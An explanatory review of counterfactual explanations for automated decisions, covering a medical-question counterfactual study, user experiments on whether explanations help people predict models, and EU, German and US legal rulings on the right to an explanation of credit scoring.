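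One question asked for the loading dose of heparin for a patient who weighs 50 kg. The dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000 units. Google's medical model, MedGemma, changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose, and then chose the target answer. In another case, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

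Only 228 of the 900 counterfactuals were valid. In 385 of the failures the change didn't move the answer to the target, in 175 it was too broad, and in 104 the model restated the target instead of changing the clinical facts. The success rate isn't comparable with those on the mapped datasets, because the target was the first option that differed from the original answer, which could require a much larger change than another option would.

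For the demographic test, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence describing the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Of the 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3 per cent) differed from the answer given without that sentence.

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals | Answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
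| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

MedGemma did best on every measure, but the other models ranked differently on the two tests. The DeepSeek model had the second most stable answers and the fewest valid counterfactuals. Six models are too few to establish how the two abilities are related, but they show that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. The change rates in the last column average 36 per cent instead of 20.3 per cent, so they seem to measure something other than single comparisons and are useful mainly for ranking the models.

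The 20.3 per cent does not measure racial or sexual bias, because answers could have changed for other reasons. The added sentence gave the patient's age as 45 unless the question began with an age that could be copied, and it could contradict the case. One prompt described a 45-year-old White man who "presents with" a 25-year-old woman visiting her doctor. MedGemma's answer changed for that version, but the cause might have been the nonsensical wording rather than race. The models also ran at a setting that makes answers vary, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues do not report how often answers changed when the prompt was unaltered. Each question's six comparisons shared one baseline answer, so a single unusual baseline could produce six apparent changes.

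GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 counterfactuals, including some that it may have written itself, and MedGemma judged the rest. No clinician checked either model's judgements. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to find cases for clinicians to review.

### Average effects and single cases

An average effect can show that a model treats one group worse even if nobody can identify a particular person who was harmed. Suppose a model rates applicants with certain names slightly lower. The difference changes the decision only for people close to the threshold. For everyone else, the nearest counterfactual will change experience or qualifications rather than the name. If the true gap in hiring decisions were 0.2 percentage points, it would still amount to 2,000 decisions in a million applications.

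But averages can also hide individual effects. A gap of 0.2 percentage points means two fewer positive decisions per 1,000 applicants. When the name is changed, two people could lose a job interview with nobody else affected, or 51 could lose one while 49 others gain one, changing the outcome for one applicant in ten. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to compare each applicant's results under both names, not only the group totals.

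A counterfactual that changes only the name can show whether the name mattered for one applicant, provided that someone repeats the runs. If a model accepts her application in 18 of 20 runs under one name and in 6 of 20 under another, randomness is a very unlikely explanation, and she has good evidence that the name mattered in her case. The result doesn't show how the model treats other applicants or which group does worse overall. To learn what else would have got her accepted, she needs a counterfactual about her qualifications. If the model writes that counterfactual, it is worth trusting only after someone has run the changed application through the model.

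## Experiments with people who receive explanations

Experiments with people measure three outcomes: satisfaction with the explanation, the ability to predict the model's decisions on new cases, and the ability to choose a change that would alter the decision. These don't always go together. For example, an applicant can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the lender's rule. Most papers on counterfactuals measure none of the three outcomes. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 such papers, of which only 21 per cent included a test with users.

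### Predicting a model before and after explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a neural network's answers. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students made predictions, saw explanations, and then predicted again. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

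About half of the responses concerned new cases without their own explanations. For the rest, students saw a case, the network's answer and an altered version of the case, and predicted the answer for the altered version. The network's answer stayed the same for half of the altered versions, so always predicting "no change" would score 50 per cent.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. One was a counterfactual, shown with the last few steps that led to it and the network's score at each step. The others were a rule that makes the network's answer very likely, a similar typical case, LIME, and a combination of the other four kinds.

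Across 2,166 responses, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71 per cent. Typical cases raised accuracy on altered versions by about 10 points, from 63 per cent. No other effect was clear, and with 20 comparisons, one false positive would be unsurprising. Counterfactuals raised accuracy on altered versions by 2.5 points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from about −9 to +14, so the experiment was too small to show whether they help.

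A counterfactual may not help people predict the effect of a different change. For one film review, the counterfactual replaced "bittersweet", "form" and "rich" with "sappy", "link" and "unique", which changed the model's prediction to negative. Students then had to predict the model's output after other replacements, including "teary" for "bittersweet". Only 7 of 13 responses were correct across the five kinds of explanation combined.

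Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but had no clear effect on accuracy.

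### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Warren and colleagues tested more people on a simpler model, recruiting 127 online to use a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the units of alcohol drunk, the length of the drinking session, body weight, gender and whether the person's stomach is full.

Each participant first judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A third group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

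| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Satisfaction and trust are each the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5. The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the group that saw only decisions, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group, although its members reported much more satisfaction and trust. Neither explanation group differed significantly in satisfaction or trust from the group that saw only decisions.

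Even the small gain in accuracy may come partly from extra data. A counterfactual about John gives the app's decision on a second case, while the causal explanation only names a feature. By the end of training, the counterfactual group had seen the app's decisions on 80 cases and the other groups on 40. To find out whether the counterfactual form itself helps, researchers would have to give the other groups 40 more cases.

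The experiment also compared *categorical* features, which have a few separate values, with *continuous* ones, which vary along a scale. From the first phase to the second, people improved on gender and stomach fullness but not on units, weight or duration. The improvement did not depend significantly on the type of explanation, so it probably came from practice. In the second phase, people did best on gender, and better on stomach fullness than on weight or duration.

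Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is categorical or continuous. Both categorical features had only two values, while duration took 60 values in the test materials and weight took 36. A categorical feature with many values, such as occupation, might therefore be as hard to learn as income. The result suggests that people would learn our lender's rule slowly, because both of its features are continuous.

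Preferences also vary with the audience. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. This is a reason to consult patients as well as doctors when designing an explanation, but satisfaction doesn't show which group understood the diagnosis better.

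### Single points and regions

A regional counterfactual gives a range of values, so it contains more information than a single point. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether people benefit from the extra information. They recruited 252 people online to act as loan applicants whom a model had refused. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Each person saw either points or regions, presented as numbers, sentences or pictures, and answered twelve questions about what would change the decisions.

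People who saw regions answered more questions correctly, felt they understood more, and were more confident in their answers than people who saw single points. Presentation style affected how quickly people answered but had no significant effect on their understanding. The advantage of regions is unsurprising, because someone with a region can often check whether a new application falls inside it, while someone with a single point usually has to guess.

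In this experiment, people who felt they understood more, or were more confident, tended to answer more questions correctly. This seems to conflict with Hase and Bansal's result, but their students rated the quality of an explanation, whereas the loan applicants rated their own understanding and their confidence in their answers.

Showing people several counterfactuals may have a similar benefit to showing them a region. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an earlier loan experiment by Bove and colleagues, in which seeing several points instead of one improved both people's measured understanding and their sense of having understood. They also cite Kuhl and colleagues, who found that people learned an abstract game faster from the nearest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. A plausible counterfactual may be easier to act on, but it lies farther from the decision boundary, so it gives a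 learner a less precise idea of where the boundary is.

### Predicting a language model

When people read a language model's own explanation, their confidence can rise much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions. For each prediction, volunteers saw the original question and GPT-4's answer to it. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer.

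Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each phase, the gain in accuracy is about 15 correct answers, which could easily be chance. These figures are too weak to support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the alteration added background facts to the question, and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the alteration.

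The volunteers' notes show how explanations helped and misled them. Some explanations included a criterion that was enough to answer the altered question. For example, one mentioned that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches only to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly inferred from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

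Hong and Roth gave the same task to language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of the stronger of two models by about 15 percentage points on average, far more than for people, though this may be partly because the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people had answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two random guessers. The gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured when language models read the explanations may therefore not carry over to people.

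### Choosing a change that works

Someone who can't predict a model's decisions in general may still be able to choose the right change for their own case. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) tested both abilities in 400 French adults, in four groups of 100 that were representative by age and gender. Participants imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months, based on six facts about them and the loan.

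One group received no explanation. A second received a table showing the points a simple model gave for each fact and the total needed for approval. The other two groups received explanations of a neural network's decision, one as SHAP values and the other as two counterfactuals. One counterfactual changed only the loan amount, and the other changed only the loan's duration.

People rated their agreement with statements about the algorithm from 1 to 7, then answered two test questions on each ability.

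| Explanation | Felt able to change the decision | Chose the right change (of 2) | Felt able to predict other cases | Predicted correctly (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| SHAP values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Two counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Counterfactuals roughly doubled the score for choosing the right change, but the score was still surprisingly low, given that both questions were about features the counterfactuals changed. One reason may be that the right answer was to ask for a larger loan (3,500 euros instead of 1,000), which many people would find hard to believe.

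SHAP values made people feel more able to act, but their choices were barely better than those of people who received no explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect this. The SHAP group did best at judging whether particular facts had counted for or against the applicant.

The points table had the best results for both abilities in the table above. But it gives the simple model's entire rule, which is far more than a typical explanation contains. No such table exists for a model with interactions like our lender's.

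A counterfactual can also lead people to a change that works but doesn't suit them. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. The counsellors read a rejection letter with an explanation, then had to choose courses that would get the student accepted on reapplying in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm had no information about when the courses ran.

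In the first experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others contained *reason codes*, a list of the features that had counted most. Both kinds of letter led to similar rates of acceptance. But when the timetable made the counterfactual's recommended courses slow to complete, people who received it chose plans that took longer. Most people with counterfactuals said they concentrated on getting the student accepted, while people with reason codes more often considered speed as well.

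Two further experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. Adding the size of each feature's influence did not significantly improve results. People given two counterfactuals got more acceptances than people given reason codes, but still made slower plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice. People liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even though they often worked as well as the alternatives or better. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers look beyond counterfactuals or, if they use them, offer several.

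### Do people generalise too far from one counterfactual?

An applicant who learns that the lender would approve (42, 10) might assume that it would also approve (45, 35), or that only income and savings matter. John-Mathews's results are the closest measured evidence that people make such mistakes. People who received counterfactuals felt more able to predict other cases than people who received no explanation, but they scored lower when tested (0.56 versus 0.78 out of 2). He suggests that counterfactuals drew people's attention to the two features they could change and away from the rest.

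This result calls for caution. The test questions were about owning life insurance and having more loans approved in the past, neither of which appeared in the counterfactuals. "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so people who had become more careful would also have scored lower. The difference had a p-value of 0.02, but it was one of 18 comparisons with the group that received no explanation, so it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple testing. The lower-scoring group also received two counterfactuals instead of one.

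Warren and colleagues found instead that counterfactuals slightly improved participants' predictions. But their participants saw 40 counterfactuals with feedback, so they could correct a wrong generalisation from one case when they reached the next. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, people who saw single points were less confident than people who saw regions, which suggests that at least some of them recognised how little a point guarantees.

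There is more evidence that explanations in general cause overconfidence. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much more confidence than accuracy. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Rules that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative made people feel they understood the app better, but did not help them predict its advice. People tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

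Researchers could test for over-generalisation directly by showing people one counterfactual, such as (42, 10), and asking whether the lender would approve (45, 35), (42, 6) and (45, 15), with "can't tell" as a possible answer. They would measure over-generalisation as the share of people who confidently expected approval at (45, 35). None of these experiments gave people response curves either, so a second group could see the curve for savings at an income of 45, which shows the gain from saving and the ceiling. A third group could see the curve and the counterfactual. If the curve reduced false confidence without making it harder for people to choose a change that would get them approved, lenders would have a good reason to include response curves in their explanations.

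## What courts and regulators ask to be explained

Companies usually give refused applicants the explanation that the law requires. In the European Union, this requirement comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and often gives that person a right to contest them. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

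### A refused phone contract

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

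An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but CK received no further information. A Vienna court had to decide what to enforce and asked an expert. He wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

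The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access is incompatible with the GDPR.

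The worry about secrecy has some basis, because a single exact counterfactual can reveal an entire linear model when distance is measured in a straight line. This risk justifies examining the particular model and explanation, as the judges require, but not refusing every request.

### One counterfactual or a sensitivity statement?

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says instead that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The press release isn't binding, and neither it nor the judgment requires this kind of explanation.

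The wording fits both methods. A variation that leads to a different result is a counterfactual, while the extent to which a variation matters sounds more like sensitivity analysis. The "result" could also be a score, since the judges give a credit profile as an example. The difference between a score and a decision matters when separate companies produce them. Dun & Bradstreet can work out how different data would have changed CK's score, but it needs the phone company's threshold to say what would have got her the contract.

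For the lender from the first section, the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 6 could receive any of these answers:

| Kind of answer | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| One counterfactual | With an income of 42 and savings of 10, you would have got the loan. |
| One-at-a-time sensitivity statement | With the same savings, you would have needed an income of 50. With the same income, no amount of savings would have been enough. |
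| Counterfactuals with their limits | You would have got the loan with any income of 50 or more, or with an income of at least 42 and savings between 10 and 30. |

A national court could accept either of the first two answers as a statement about variation. But a single counterfactual mentions only the features that change, so it may not show which data the lender used, as happened with race in the law-school experiment. A lender that gives one counterfactual should at least add a list of the data it used. The sensitivity statement mentions both features but makes savings look useless. The third answer is the safest way to comply. If a model is too complex to describe that fully, an Explanation Card could give the limits around one counterfactual.

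CK would still have trouble checking any of these answers. One query is enough to test a counterfactual, but only Dun & Bradstreet can run it. The judges did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, but they held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the score sent to CK and the one behind the refusal.

### SCHUFA and the weight of each type of data

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which people had asked SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, to explain their scores. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports that SCHUFA, by its own account, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country.

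*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a claimant who had received a table of scores with ratings for each type of data, such as past payment problems and length of credit history. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent across enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA did not explain why. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was.

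The federal judges set that order aside, but their reasons favour the claimants on several points. If a score counts as an automated decision under Article 22, SCHUFA can't just list types of data with ratings from "++" to "– –". It has to explain how it arrives at each rating, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. It doesn't have to disclose the formula or every step of the calculation. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm.

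The Dresden court now has to decide whether each score significantly affected the claimant, which requires that a bank or other business relied heavily on it. If SCHUFA sent a score and a refusal followed soon afterwards, the court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that, so the claimants don't need to see the bank's files. The court must also establish whether SCHUFA ever sends its "base score" to businesses. If it doesn't, there is probably no right to have that score explained. The claimants have to reword their requests about the "strongest" criteria and the score's informativeness because both were too vague. Pfitzer adds that the GDPR gives no right to information about a scoring model's scientific reliability.

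Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, objects that people can now demand an explanation of the calculation only after it has lost them a contract. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants advice. An applicant who needed another 4 in savings could have waited to apply if she had known, but by the time she finds out she has already been refused. The delay matters less for people who want to contest a decision, since they can't do so until it has been made.

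The duty to explain weights is easiest to meet for a table of points, where each feature has its own number, but a model with interactions has no single number for each feature. The original lender could truthfully give the weight of savings as 2 per cent (their share of the variance in decisions) or as five sevenths (their share of our applicant's nearest change), so a weight means little without an explanation of how the lender calculated it.

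In an earlier case, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data, what the claimant's score would have been without that item. This one-at-a-time test can miss the effect of similar items, so the court also ordered SCHUFA to remove such items together and report the combined effect if none of them makes a difference individually. For example, if a score falls by the same amount whether someone has one unpaid bill or three, removing any one of the three changes nothing, but removing all three raises the score. The order does not require this for dissimilar features that matter only in combination, such as our applicant's income and savings.

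New German rules on scoring were due to take effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), an industry association, had objected in particular to an earlier draft's absolute ban on using address data. An auditor could check compliance with such a ban by altering only the addresses in many files and seeing whether any score changed.

### The AI Act and American credit law

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set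 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

If a loan officer could overrule the model's score, the applicant would need to know how much the officer relied on it, so a counterfactual about the score alone wouldn't be enough under Article 86.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

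That last allowance could mislead an applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 35 whom the original lender refused. Her notice might simply give "savings" as a reason, and she would naturally try to save more, although her savings are already too high for this lender.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a points score. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The two can disagree. The simpler lender from earlier gives 2 points per unit of income and 1 per unit of savings, so our applicant has 80 points for income and 6 for savings. Suppose the averages are as follows:

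| Comparison group | Average income points | Average savings points | Applicant's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 88 | 12 | Income, by 8 |
| All applicants | 84 | 15 | Savings, by 9 |

With two features, the lender can list both. With forty, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant ever sees.

### Assumptions behind counterfactuals and reasons

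Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that both kinds of explanation depend on assumptions that often fail:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something that a person can do.
- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- A feature matters only for the decision in question.
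- The model doesn't change over time, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes.

The third assumption has had less attention than the others. An applicant who cancels her health insurance to raise her savings may get the loan but be worse off. The lender can't prevent this by improving its distance formula unless it knows about the rest of her life, and Barocas and colleagues point out that respecting her choices could require intruding on her privacy.

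Later research answers some of the objections. Causal recourse recommends actions instead of changes in features, though it relies on causal equations that are hard to obtain. Offering several counterfactuals lets an applicant choose the one that suits her best without telling the lender why. The lender can also test a range of values and warn her of an upper limit, and it can promise to honour its advice after retraining the model. Wachter and colleagues' original defence of counterfactuals still holds when the aim is to find errors.

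The objections are therefore strongest when either kind of explanation is used as advice. They apply especially to American notices, which may omit both the direction and the size of the change needed.

### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Under the EU ruling, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) had already expressed doubt that counterfactuals would give people enough information to contest a decision in court. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) develop that doubt into a formal argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

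Courts and regulators judge a lender by its own standard. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x will repay, and let τ be the lender's threshold. The correct decision given those features is to approve when p(x) > τ. In practice, the lender relies on a model's estimate of p and the features in its records, and either may be wrong.

Suppose our applicant learns that (42, 10) would have been approved, and argues that people so similar should get the same decision. If she is right, the lender decided one of the two cases wrongly. But the mistake could be the approval at (42, 10), in which case the lender was right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere in the neighbourhood.

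A conflict with LIME proves even less. If the model's estimated chance of repayment falls slightly as income rises, some nearby estimates may be wrong, but all of them could still be correctly below the threshold. The same argument applies to *anchors*, which are conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in cases similar to the one being explained.

The paper proposes three kinds of evidence that give better grounds for reversing a decision. The simplest is proof that a record is wrong. If the applicant can prove that her income was 43 and her savings were 12, and the model approves those values, then a lender that trusts its model should approve her. To check the model's decision on those values, she needs *what-if access*, which is permission to run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses. Her queries then form a small perturbation test around her true circumstances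 instead of the nearest boundary. Correcting an error isn't always enough, since the lender would still refuse her if her income were 42 but her savings really were 6.

Disagreement between equally good models is also a good reason for a person to review a case, though a weaker one than a proven error in the data. Suppose a lender could have trained ten models by the same process, and seven of them refuse an applicant while three approve her. If refusal is correct, a randomly chosen model has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong; if approval is correct, the chance is 70 per cent. The process therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. This doesn't mean that her actual refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, because refusal may be the right answer.

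The applicant can also offer relevant facts that the model never used, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that optimal predictions from more evidence lead to no more wrong decisions on average. If all wrong decisions count equally, this is guaranteed only when the decision threshold is 50 per cent. For example, a lender with a threshold of 80 per cent would approve a group whose chance of repayment is 81 per cent, and 19 per cent of those decisions would be wrong. If new evidence then split the group into equal halves with repayment chances of 79 and 83 per cent, the lender would refuse the first half, most of whom would have repaid. The share of wrong decisions would rise to (79 + 17)/2 = 48 per cent.

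The lender may still prefer the new decisions. A threshold of 80 per cent makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower, and with those costs its average loss falls slightly, from 0.76 to about 0.74. More evidence improves decisions when they are judged by the lender's costs, which aren't always the same as the applicant's.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a view supports letting people submit new facts, and the EU judges confirmed that people can check whether the data about them are correct. What-if access and reports of disagreement between models require a broader reading of the right to an explanation, which the judges neither adopted nor excluded in *Dun & Bradstreet*. If a national court accepted that reading, it could require a company to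 let an applicant test the inputs she considers correct, as well as tell her about a variation the company chose.
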